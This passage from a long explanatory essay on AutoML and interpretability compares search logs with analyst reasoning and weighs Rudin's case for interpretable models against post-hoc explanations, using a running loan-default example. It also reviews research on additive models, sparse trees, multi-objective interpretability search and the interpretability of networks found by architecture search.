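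The slogan is therefore a demand that some products met and others did not. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022) make a similar demand in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*. They write that AutoML aims "to remove the necessity for human engagement, not the option", but concede that many current tools are black boxes. They add that this opacity may make models less accurate, because users who cannot follow what a tool is doing cannot contribute what they know about the problem.

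### Does showing more of the process help?

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra information makes people more willing to use the models an automated search produces. The study began with four graduate students, who spent 30 minutes with each of four commercial tools while thinking aloud. All four students had trouble understanding the tools' processes, and one said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

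The researchers then chose two features to add to a tool. The first was charts showing how the values in each input column were distributed, with short written explanations. The second was a diagram of feature engineering, which showed the transformations the tool had applied to the data and the accuracy after each step.

The main experiment involved 20 students with some experience of machine learning, 15 of them graduates. They read packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, with the company's name removed, rather than using a live tool. The screenshots showed a run that had produced four pipelines for approving loans. The base packet already contained performance metrics, a feature-importance chart and a picture of how the tool created the pipelines. Each student saw the base packet and one richer packet, in random order. The richer packet added the charts for ten students and the diagram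 for the other ten.

| Measure | Base packet | Packet with an added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the pipelines | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The increases in trust and self-rated understanding were both statistically significant. Nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would deploy a pipeline, as would seven of the ten who saw the charts. The groups were too small to tell whether one feature worked better than the other.

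The jump from three to 16 is striking because the pipelines had not improved. The charts describe the input data, not how the search chose a pipeline or whether the pipeline is any good. Seeing the data may have given the students good reason to worry less, or a packet that looked fuller may simply have reassured them. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to include a deliberately faulty pipeline and see whether the added information helped anyone reject it.

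The same students also sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by its importance for trust. Performance metrics came first, how the tool had prepared the raw data came third, and how it had tuned the hyperparameters came last. The low ranking of tuning is awkward both for critics, who say this part of the search is hidden, and for defenders, who say a log reveals it. Two students said tuning would matter more in research than in building a loan model. Drozdal and colleagues caution that professional data scientists may want different information, and that the ranking may apply only to first impressions of a tool.

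### Trust and understanding

More trust does not imply more understanding. In the experiment, students' willingness to deploy a pipeline correlated more closely with their trust (0.67) than with their self-rated understanding (0.38). Students rated their understanding by agreeing or disagreeing with nine statements, such as "I understand how estimators are selected", and were not tested on it.

In 2019, Xanthopoulos had 19 people, most of them beginners, use three AutoML services to build models that predicted whether a patient had an irregular heartbeat. They then had to report the model's performance after training, its type, its two most important features and its performance on new data. These answers can be checked against the results, but a person could copy all four from the screen without knowing why the service had chosen that model. Xanthopoulos used the questions only to find out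 how easily new users could locate the results. A test of understanding would have to ask for something that is not on the screen, such as how the model would change if one column of the data were removed.

### Five thousand trials and a missing analyst

Suppose the lender's search leaves a log of 5,000 trials, each with its settings and validation error. Even without special methods for analysing the log, the lender can filter it for logistic regression and see how many trials used that model and how close their lowest validation error was to the winner's. The lender does not have to read the whole log, which would take 83 hours at a minute per trial and would probably not give a clear idea of the design. An analyst who kept no notes could not offer the same evidence about a rejected model.

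The log also contains the number of trials, which affects how far to believe the winning score. Imagine that every candidate has a true error rate of 12% and that the lender measures it on 6,400 validation rows. The standard error of each measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{6400}} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4 percentage points. If the measurement errors were independent, the luckiest of ten candidates would on average appear to have an error rate of about 11.4%, and the luckiest of 5,000 about 10.5%. The real effect is smaller, because all the candidates face the same validation rows. A test set that nobody has touched gives an honest figure in either case, but Gencoglu and colleagues say that researchers often do without one. An analyst who has lost count of the versions cannot even estimate how lucky the best one was.

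Suppose the lender has a hand-built model whose author has left the firm. Any programmer can read the code and see that one line drops every loan made before 2015. The author may have done this because the lending rules changed that year, because the older records were unreliable, or because the validation score went up. The lender can no longer ask, and it has no record of the reason or the alternatives. It would know more about an automatically designed model that came with a log of the search.

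However, the people who set up an automated pipeline can also leave. Somebody at the lender chose the metric and deleted the debt-collector column before the search began, and the log of trials may not record why.

### Records, reasons and rationalisations

Critics of AutoML can reply that a record of trials doesn't explain the results. The log may show that trees of depth six beat trees of depth five, but the risk department wants to know why they did and whether they will again. Philipp, who is scathing about hand design, similarly complains that architecture search gives human designers few insights they can use because it treats networks as black boxes.

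Defenders can answer that the analyst's reasons may be rationalisations. If Gencoglu and colleagues are right, designers often find what works first and explain it afterwards. A confident explanation produced this way could mislead the risk department more than an admission that nobody knows why the design works.

Yet a reason invented afterwards can still be true, and people can test it. If the analyst says that the ratio of repayment to income should keep its meaning in a recession, the lender can check whether a model with that ratio performs better on loans from the last recession than a model without it, provided it still has the data. Whether the reason passes such a test matters more than when the designer thought of it. People can test hypotheses about a model found by automated search in the same way, but somebody has to come up with them first, whereas an analyst who chose the ratio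 deliberately already has one.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. Analysts and an AutoML tool would build models of similar accuracy from the same loan data, with a leaking column planted in some of it. Some reviewers would get the hand-built models with notes the analysts made at the time, others would get the AutoML models with their logs, and the rest would get the models alone. All of them would then say which models relied on the leak, which would do badly on next year's loans, and whether a simpler model would have done as well. If the notes improved the reviewers' answers much more than the logs did, the critics would be right that automation loses something important. If the logs helped as much, or the notes did not help at all, the case for a second layer of opacity would be weak.

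Another useful test would be to remove each component that designers call important and measure whether accuracy falls where they say it should. The more often the designers were wrong, the less explanation would be lost by automating their work.

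## Two proposed remedies: interpretable models, or explanations added afterwards

The lender still owes the refused applicant an explanation of the 21%. It can replace the average of nine models with a single model that its staff can read, or it can keep the average and add a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining complex ones. Others think post-hoc explanations are imperfect but too useful to give up.

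### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation matching everything a complex model computes would be equivalent to the model, making the model unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Suppose a small decision tree agrees with the lender's nine models on 90% of applicants. A refused applicant who is given the tree's explanation cannot tell whether they are among the 10% for whom the tree and the models disagree.

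Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history carry. The same could happen at the lender. Years in the current job and years since the first credit account both tend to rise with age, so an explanation might reproduce the predictions using years in the job when the model uses years since the first account. The lender would then wrongly tell some applicants that their short time in the job counted against them.

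This logical point, however, applies only to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A statement such as "with no missed payments, the model would have put your risk at 8%" can be exactly true of any model, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. For example, one applicant may find it easier to pay off some debt, and another to borrow less.

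Complex models are also harder to use in practice. A loan officer may know that an applicant missed two payments while in hospital. If the officer can see how much the missed payments added to the score, they can discount them, but with nine averaged models there is no obvious way to do so. Having many inputs also makes errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. When something goes wrong, staff have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation.

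Rudin also thinks black boxes are unnecessary for most tables with meaningful columns, because simpler models tend to do about as well. Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team made larger gains by using the results to find and correct faults in the data.

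### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

The theoretical part of the argument concerns the Rashomon set, the models that score nearly as well as the best one. Rudin reasons that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this idea precise using geometry. It treats complicated models as points in a space, with similar models close together, and assumes that each has a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it. If the accurate models fill a region large enough to hold a ball of radius $\delta$, the model at the centre of that ball has a simple neighbour that is also inside the region and therefore accurate.

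Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the region should often be large. Two borrowers with identical rows in the loan table may have different outcomes because one falls ill. Such noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, which leads the analyst to use a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves the last step for decision trees, showing that shallower trees have a larger fraction in the Rashomon set, under assumptions about the features and the leaves.

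The argument doesn't apply to every problem. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so image recognition has little noise of this kind, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Even for tabular data, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concedes that it is easy to construct cases with extremely small Rashomon sets. Proving that a simple model exists also doesn't produce the model. The lender has a good reason to look for a readable model, but it has to try before it will know whether one exists for its data.

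Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, wrote in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed. Rudin recounts that Hoadley had found that all the models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and that a scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm, and that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models of the time were linear models and poorly optimised trees.

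If many models are about equally good, the lender can also choose among them. A post-hoc explanation has to approximate one fixed model, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone who wants a readable model can pick from all the equally good ones, known as the Rashomon set. Loan officers could reject a model whose curve for income makes no sense and ask for another.

### One applicant in an additive model

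An additive model for the lender has the form

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of default, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the curve for that feature. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the sum never yields a probability below 0 or above 1. The software usually shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the data, which makes $\beta_0$ the score of an average borrower.

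To score the refused applicant, one reads a height off each of six curves and adds them up. The numbers here are invented.

| Part of the model | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score $\beta_0$ | | −2.60 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.90 |
| Loan amount | 15,000 | +0.50 |
| Income | 30,000 | +0.15 |
| Term | 5 years | +0.10 |
| First credit account | 12 years ago | −0.12 |
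| Time in current job | 9 years | −0.25 |
| Total | | −1.32 |

A log-odds of −1.32 corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.32})$, or 21%. The table shows the entire calculation. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.20 for zero missed payments, the loan officer can work out that a clean record would have lowered the total to −2.42 and the risk to about 8%.

The contributions are in log-odds, which few applicants will find intuitive. The +0.90 that raises this applicant's risk from 10% to 21% would raise a very safe borrower's risk from 3% to 7%, so an officer who reads it as a fixed number of percentage points will misjudge its effect.

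A plain additive model also cannot express interactions. A loan of 15,000 might be much riskier for someone who earns 30,000 than for someone who earns 90,000, but the curve for loan amount gives both the same contribution. The usual solution is to add terms for selected pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal{I}} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the list of pairs, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface that one can draw as a heat map. If the surface for income and loan amount adds 0.30 for this applicant, the estimated risk rises to 26.5%.

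### How boosting draws the curves

The explainable boosting machine builds such a model from small trees. The software starts with the same prediction for everyone and computes each past borrower's residual, which is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted risk. It fits a tiny tree to these residuals using only income and adds a small fraction of that tree to the income curve. Then it recomputes the residuals, does the same for loan amount, and continues through the other features, repeating the whole cycle many times. Since each tree uses only one feature, the income trees add up to one step-shaped curve. The software then ranks the possible pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error and fits a surface for each of the top pairs, up to a limit the user sets.

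Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, list several drawbacks of the method. Training is slow, and every column ends up in the model because the software processes each one in turn. The curves often wiggle, and at the time the method could not force a curve to go only up or only down. Lenders often need that guarantee so that, for example, a third missed payment cannot lower the estimated risk.

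Componentwise boosting, the method in the AutoML system of Coors and colleagues, handles the columns differently. In each round the software fits every candidate curve to the residuals but adds only the best one:

$$\hat f^{[m]}(x) = \hat f^{[m-1]}(x) + \nu\, b_{k^{[m]}}(x)$$

Here $b_{k^{[m]}}$ is the candidate selected in round $m$, and the learning rate $\nu$ shrinks its contribution. A column whose candidates are never selected stays out of the model. Each numerical column has two candidates, a straight line and a smooth deviation from that line. Both are given equal flexibility so that the deviation is not selected merely because it can curve.

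The system moves from curves to pairs, and from pairs to deep trees, when the validation loss fails to improve twice in a row. Before the second stage, a random forest of 500 very shallow trees identifies promising pairs, and the system keeps only the most frequent ones. The search has only two hyperparameters to tune, the learning rate and the share of pairs to keep, so it leaves little to explain compared with a search over dozens of algorithms. The deep trees of the third stage are still a black box, and Coors and colleagues treat the trees' share of the improvement as a measure of how far to trust the readable part. A lender that must explain every decision in full can leave out the third stage.

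### Sparse trees, point scores and formulas

A decision tree reads as a series of questions, such as "more than one missed payment?" and then "repayment above 30% of income?". The classic algorithm, CART, from 1984, picks the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and never reconsiders. It can miss two questions that are useful only together, and the resulting tree may be much larger than it needs to be. Newer methods optimise the whole tree at once. Rudin writes the task as

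$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f \text{ misclassifies row } i] + \alpha\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the family of permitted trees, $\text{size}(f)$ can be the number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the price of each leaf. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001, so that a leaf must remove at least a tenth of a percentage point of error to earn its place. A tree with five leaves that gets 6.5% of the loans wrong scores 7.0%. A tree with eight leaves and an error of 6.3% scores 7.1% and loses.

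Trying every tree would take far too long, so the software uses theorems to rule out large groups of trees without checking each one. CORELS, which does this for lists of if-then rules, took less than a minute to find the best list for data on rearrests in Broward County, Florida. That list had three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, and according to Rudin it was as accurate as COMPAS.

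A related method, RiskSLIM, produces point scores. It fits a logistic regression in which every weight must be a whole number between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each nonzero weight. The lender might get a card with one point for each of three warning signs and minus one for a long credit history, and an officer could add up the score without a computer.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula. It starts with random expressions made of columns, numbers and operations such as addition, division and logarithms. It usually improves them by evolution, for example by swapping parts between two expressions or changing a plus sign to a minus. The user then picks a compromise between error and length. On the loan table, the search might rediscover the ratio of repayment to income, which an additive model cannot form from separate curves for each. But short formulas aren't always clear, and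 few loan officers could say what the logarithm of income divided by the square root of the term means. *CoFrNets* (Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2025) instead obtains formulas from a neural network that computes continued fractions. Software can expand these into a series whose coefficients show the effect of each feature and combination of features. One version gives each feature its own fraction and is therefore an additive model.

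### Making a search return a readable model

The simplest way for the lender to get such a model from AutoML is to remove every algorithm from $\mathcal A$ in the CASH formula except, say, additive models, sparse trees and logistic regression. The search then tunes and compares these as usual. Zöller and colleagues cite one study in which such a restriction caused no significant loss of accuracy, but they add that a readable model is not enough to explain the whole pipeline. The lender also has to restrict the preprocessing, because a preprocessing step could still merge income and loan amount into one obscure column.

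This restriction forces the lender to decide what counts as readable before it knows what readability costs. Schneider and colleagues avoid that by searching for accuracy and simplicity together. Their system minimises four quantities at once:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\left(\widehat{\mathrm{GE}},\; NF,\; NI,\; NNM\right)$$

$\widehat{\mathrm{GE}}$ is the estimated error on new data. $NF$ is the share of features the model uses, meaning those that can change a prediction when changed alone. $NI$ is the share of feature pairs that interact, meaning that the model cannot be written as a sum of one part that omits the first feature and another that omits the second. $NNM$ is the share of features for which an increase can raise some predictions and lower others.

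Usually no single model is best on all four. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search returns the models that nothing else dominates, known as the Pareto set. The lender might see these four candidates, scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower:

| Candidate | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
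|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 6 |
| B | 0.79 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 6 |
| C | 0.80 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 6 |
| D | 0.78 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 6 |

B dominates D, so the search drops D and returns the other three. The lender can see that moving from B to C would raise AUC by 0.01 but lose nearly all the simplicity. A search that ranked only by AUC would have returned C without showing this tradeoff.

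Schneider and colleagues look for such models with an evolutionary search that sorts the features into groups. Features interact only within their group. One group holds the features that the model ignores, and each of the others may be restricted so that its features can push predictions in only one direction. Mutation moves features between groups. The models are boosted trees that obey these limits.

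Across 20 datasets, the search found a model that dominated the tuned explainable boosting machine in an average of 46% of runs. The scoring favored the search, however, because it counted every feature in an explainable boosting machine as non-monotone, even one whose curve only rose, on the grounds that the method could not guarantee monotone curves. Schneider and colleagues also admit that a model with low scores on all three measures can still be complex. Candidate B might consist of 300 trees, and the lender would probably plot its effects with a post-hoc method, though with so few interactions the plots would be much less likely to mislead.

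### When a readable model stops being readable

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and elsewhere describes simple models as ones that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Many models classed as interpretable are too big for that. With 300 columns, an explainable boosting machine has 300 curves, and it could also include surfaces for some of the 44,850 possible pairs of columns. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. Each applicant's result still depends on at most ten conditions, so the lender could explain any one refusal even though nobody could take in the whole tree.

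Interactions between features make additive models hard to interpret sooner than the number of features does. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a bicycle rental model in which the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces. No single plot shows the hour's full effect, and because each surface depends on two features, a prediction no longer divides into one contribution per feature. The paper's alternative is to draw several curves for the same feature, such as one for the hour on working days and another for days off. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heat maps. However, the number of curves can also grow, and a prediction may jump at the boundary between two curves in a way that is hard to see on the plot.

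Correlated columns cause a subtler problem. Suppose the loan table has both applicants' stated income and the income on their tax returns, and the two are nearly identical. For a high earner, one additive model might give −0.3 for stated income and 0 for taxed income, while another might give −0.9 and +0.6. Their predictions are almost the same, and both sets of curves accurately show how their models work, but the second seems to show that a high taxed income makes people more likely to default. Staff who read the curves as facts about borrowers would be misled even though the model is transparent.

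### What a post-hoc report offers

Post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so nobody at the lender has to define readability in advance or solve a hard optimisation problem. The search can use any algorithm, and the lender keeps whatever accuracy the search achieves. The methods are also easy to obtain. Most of the commercial AutoML tools that Calefato and colleagues examined already had them, and *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) notes that companies such as IBM provide separate toolkits.

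A report that combined the techniques Zöller and colleagues describe would probably open with a chart of permutation importance, to show which columns matter most. Partial dependence curves for the leading columns would follow, perhaps with a thin line for each borrower behind the average. These thin lines, called individual conditional expectation curves, show how each borrower's predicted risk would change with, for example, the loan term. If a longer term lowers the predicted risk for low earners and raises it for high earners, the average curve may be flat, and only the thin lines show that the term matters.

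The report might also contain a global surrogate, a small tree trained to imitate the nine models' predictions instead of the real outcomes, with a measure of how often the two agree. It would include a local explanation for the refused applicant. LIME generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show roughly which features matter near this applicant, and may be wrong for anyone else. The report might also include a chart of Shapley-based scores for the applicant.

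An officer could easily mistake such a report for a description of the model's reasoning. Rudin proposes calling the contents "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would be more accurate.

### Where the two sides answer each other

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors often give reasons for a diagnosis that do not match how they reached it, and patients rely on those reasons anyway. Scientific models can also help people understand the world even when they are literally false. On this view, an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict how the output would change and decide when to overrule it.

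The comparison with science has a weakness. Physicists who ignore friction generally know when it will matter, but someone using a surrogate tree that correctly imitates nine models for 90% of applicants can't tell from the tree which applicants are in the other 10%. The comparison with doctors may also be weaker than it seems, because an earlier doubt about hand-built models was that designers explain their choices after the fact.

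Experiments have found mixed results on whether the explanations help people. Hatherley and colleagues cite one in which radiologists working with an AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI highlighted the relevant areas of the X-ray. In another, explanations made people better at predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. But they also report studies in which explanations increased uncritical reliance on the AI or made the team of human and machine perform worse. In one study, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The radiologists' result may not apply to lending. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether there is a lesion, while a loan officer has no similar way to check a bar that assigns 9 percentage points to missed payments.

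Either remedy is much better than neither for catching gross errors. One neural network for chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but concedes that "even an explainable model" would have too. Similarly, the debt-collector column in the loan table would produce a huge jump in an additive model's curve and would come first in a chart of permutation importance.

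The main objection to interpretable models, apart from accuracy, is the work they take. Rudin agrees that building them can take more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Companies that sell individual predictions would also lose money if customers could copy the model onto a card. Rudin therefore suggests rules for important decisions. A strict rule would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

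AutoML makes the milder rule easy to follow. The lender could run its search again with only readable models allowed and publish both scores. This would take some computing time and a decision about which models to allow. A poor second score would be some evidence that the complex model is justified, but weaker evidence if the lender gave the second search less time or worse features.

Philosophers of medicine are divided too. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on proven performance, and interpretability by design, and finds interpretability by design the most promising for models that must work in new hospitals and alongside doctors. Hatherley and colleagues argue that there is no single black-box problem with a single solution, and recommend combining explanations with information about how the developers designed and tested the system. For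 the lender, this information would include the search log and the reasons for choosing the search space.

### Readable models that borrow from black boxes

Some recent methods use a complex model to build a simple one. One of them produced the separate curves for working days and days off. It first trains a black box, such as boosted trees, and uses it to find where a feature's effect changes. It then fits the curves to the real data, so the black box makes none of the predictions.

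In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a tabular foundation model, TabPFN, to choose which interactions an additive model may include. They give TabPFN the dataset and apply a post-hoc method to each row to find combinations of features that jointly affect TabPFN's predictions. They then pass the most frequent combinations to the additive model, an explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves and surfaces from the data as usual, not from TabPFN. Across 79 small datasets, selecting interactions this way generally led to better predictions than the standard way of ranking pairs.

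Errors in post-hoc explanation do less harm in this arrangement. If it suggests a useless pair of features, the additive model may lose a little accuracy or gain an uninformative heat map, but the applicant's explanation is still exactly what the model computed. However, the choice of pairs is not very stable. When Jia and colleagues reduced the samples for the analysis from 500 to 400, on average only six of the eight selected combinations stayed the same. The method also allows combinations of three features, which no ordinary plot can show, and all the datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features, while the lender has 40,000 rows.

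*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the foundation model. It replaces the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The lender could tell the applicant that the 21% comes from the outcomes of past borrowers whom the model treats as similar, and list those with the most weight. If 30 borrowers carry nearly all the weight, an officer can look through their files. If the weight is spread over thousands, the list is useless, so Miftachov and colleagues measure the spread and let the user narrow it, with some loss of accuracy. But the network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and nobody can read how it does so.

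They also describe GAMformer, a foundation model that takes in a table and produces the curves of an additive model in one pass. The lender could plot every curve and trace how the applicant's score was calculated, but it would not know why the network produced that particular income curve. It could still compare the curve with its own borrowers' default rates at each income level.

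## Whether networks found by search are harder to inspect than hand-built ones

People mostly use neural networks for images, language and molecules, where few interpretable alternatives exist. One researcher interviewed by Xin and colleagues could view every layer of a logo detector found by search but still could not say what it was doing. Whether automation makes this problem worse depends on whether networks found by search tend to be harder to understand than those designed by people. If they do, logs cannot remove the added opacity.

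Nobody seems to have compared networks found by search with hand-built ones on the same inspection tests while matching them for data, size and accuracy. Apart from one small comparison on molecules, the evidence is indirect. None of it concerns boosted trees, so it matters to the lender only if the lender's search includes neural networks.

### Searching for networks that keep classes apart

Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, built XNAS, which searches for accurate networks whose internal activity is also easy to tell apart by class. XNAS designs only a small module, the cell, which the network repeats many times inside a fixed frame. A cell has four points that hold data and six connections between them. Each connection gets one of five operations: a large convolution (a filter that slides across the image), a small convolution,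 pooling (averaging neighbouring values), copying the data unchanged, or nothing. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible designs, of which only 6,466 are structurally distinct.

The second objective is a score named introspectability:

$$\text{Introspectability} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b} D(m_a, m_b)$$

$K$ is the number of classes, which form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. $m_a$ is a vector of the average activity of every unit in every layer for validation images of class $a$. $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance over all pairs of classes.

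A network for the lender would have only two classes, defaulters and good borrowers, so there would be only one distance to measure. Suppose it had two units, with average activity (3, 1) for defaulters and (1, 3) for good borrowers. The cosine of the angle between these is 0.6, so the score is 0.4. If good borrowers produced (3, 2) instead, the score would be about 0.04, and it would be hard to tell from the units which kind of borrower the network had just processed.

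Carmichael and colleagues ran an evolutionary search twice on each of three image collections, once rewarding accuracy alone and once rewarding accuracy and the score. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-16-120 even smaller photographs in 120 classes. For ImageNet-16-120, the score also weights each pair of classes by how closely their names are related in WordNet, a database of English words.

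| Dataset | Search rewards | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| MNIST | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

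On CIFAR-10, the two-objective search raised the median readability score from 0.077 to 0.196, while the best accuracy stayed about the same. These two figures describe different networks, however. The median accuracy fell by almost ten points, and the most accurate networks tended to have low readability scores. On MNIST, where nearly every design works, the second objective hardly changed the median readability score.

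Accurate networks had more convolutions and less pooling, while networks that scored high on interpretability had the reverse. Carmichael and colleagues found that this conflict between accuracy and interpretability grew as tasks got harder. They note that this seems to contradict Rudin's claim that there is no general trade-off between the two, although all their networks came from one family.

Adding the score to the training objective as well, so that each network learns to separate the classes, raised the median on CIFAR-10 further, to 0.249. The best accuracy was 87.7%, but training was several orders of magnitude slower.

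### What the score measures and what it misses

The score does seem to measure a useful property. In one test, Carmichael and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of the CIFAR-10 images and used each network's internal activity to flag suspicious images. Among the fifth ranked most suspicious, the detection rate for wrong labels was about 20% higher for networks with high scores.

In another test, the researchers checked whether classes with similar internal activity were also the ones a network confused. The correlation was 0.85 for high-scoring networks and 0.59 for low-scoring ones. In one network, cats and dogs had the most similar internal activity and were also the pair it confused most often. Someone debugging that network could have found the weakness from its activity alone, but extra training to push the two classes apart brought only a modest improvement.

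All these tests used software to inspect the networks, rather than asking people to work out what the networks were doing. A high score does not show what any particular unit responds to. A network's internal representations of cats and dogs could be far apart because it had learned that dogs are usually photographed on grass.

The score is also easy to game. Carmichael and colleagues explain that anyone with access to the network could attach blocks after the output that would add well-separated activity without affecting predictions. Even without cheating, the search found some designs that scored highly but predicted no better than chance.

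The study did not score any hand-built networks, which is its largest gap for the dispute about automation. It compares two searches with different goals, and the results suggest that pursuing accuracy alone leads to networks with tangled internal activity. People who design networks by hand usually pursue accuracy too. If that tangles networks, their designs could score just as badly, and they would have to give up some accuracy to do better.

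### Why popular searches choose wide, shallow cells

Searched networks differ from other possible networks in at least one systematic way. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, drew the wiring of cells from five well-known searches, including DARTS and AmoebaNet, and found that the cells tended to be about as wide and shallow as the search space allowed. A cell is wide if most of its intermediate steps take their data directly from the cell's inputs, and shallow if the longest route from input to output has few steps. The DARTS cell has a depth of three, and the minimum is two.

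The cause appears to be a shortcut in the searches. Fully training every candidate would take too long, so the searches compare partly trained networks, which favors those that learn quickly. To test this, Shu and colleagues kept the operations in each cell, rewired the connections at random, and trained the resulting networks. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily, and learning slowed as the cells became narrower and deeper. At a high learning rate, one rewired version did not learn at all. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference.

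A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose every step in a cell just multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. In the widest cell, step $i$ computes $W^{(i)}x$ directly from the input $x$. In the narrowest, the data first pass through all the earlier steps, which gives $W^{(i)}W^{(i-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}x$. Let $L^{(i)}$ be a bound on how abruptly the gradient can change as training adjusts $W^{(i)}$ in the wide cell. The corresponding bound for the narrow cell is

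$$\hat L^{(i)} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{(j)}\right) L^{(i)}$$

where $\lambda^{(j)}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W^{(j)}$, roughly the most that step $j$ can stretch its input. With three earlier steps that each stretch by 1.5, the bound is about 3.4 times larger. The gradient is then a less reliable guide to the next adjustment, and training tends to be slower.

Faster learning did not always lead to higher accuracy. When Shu and colleagues rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, the error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But it rose for four of the five on CIFAR-10 and for all five on a third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet. The differences were mostly small; for DARTS, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.67% to 2.73%.

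The odd wiring of these networks therefore has an explanation unrelated to subject matter such as cats or dogs, just as people favour matrix multiplication because graphics processors do it quickly. Shu and colleagues did not test whether wide, shallow cells are harder to inspect. A shallow cell gives an investigator fewer successive steps to trace, though the full networks in the study stacked 20 cells.

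### Fragile is not the same as unreadable

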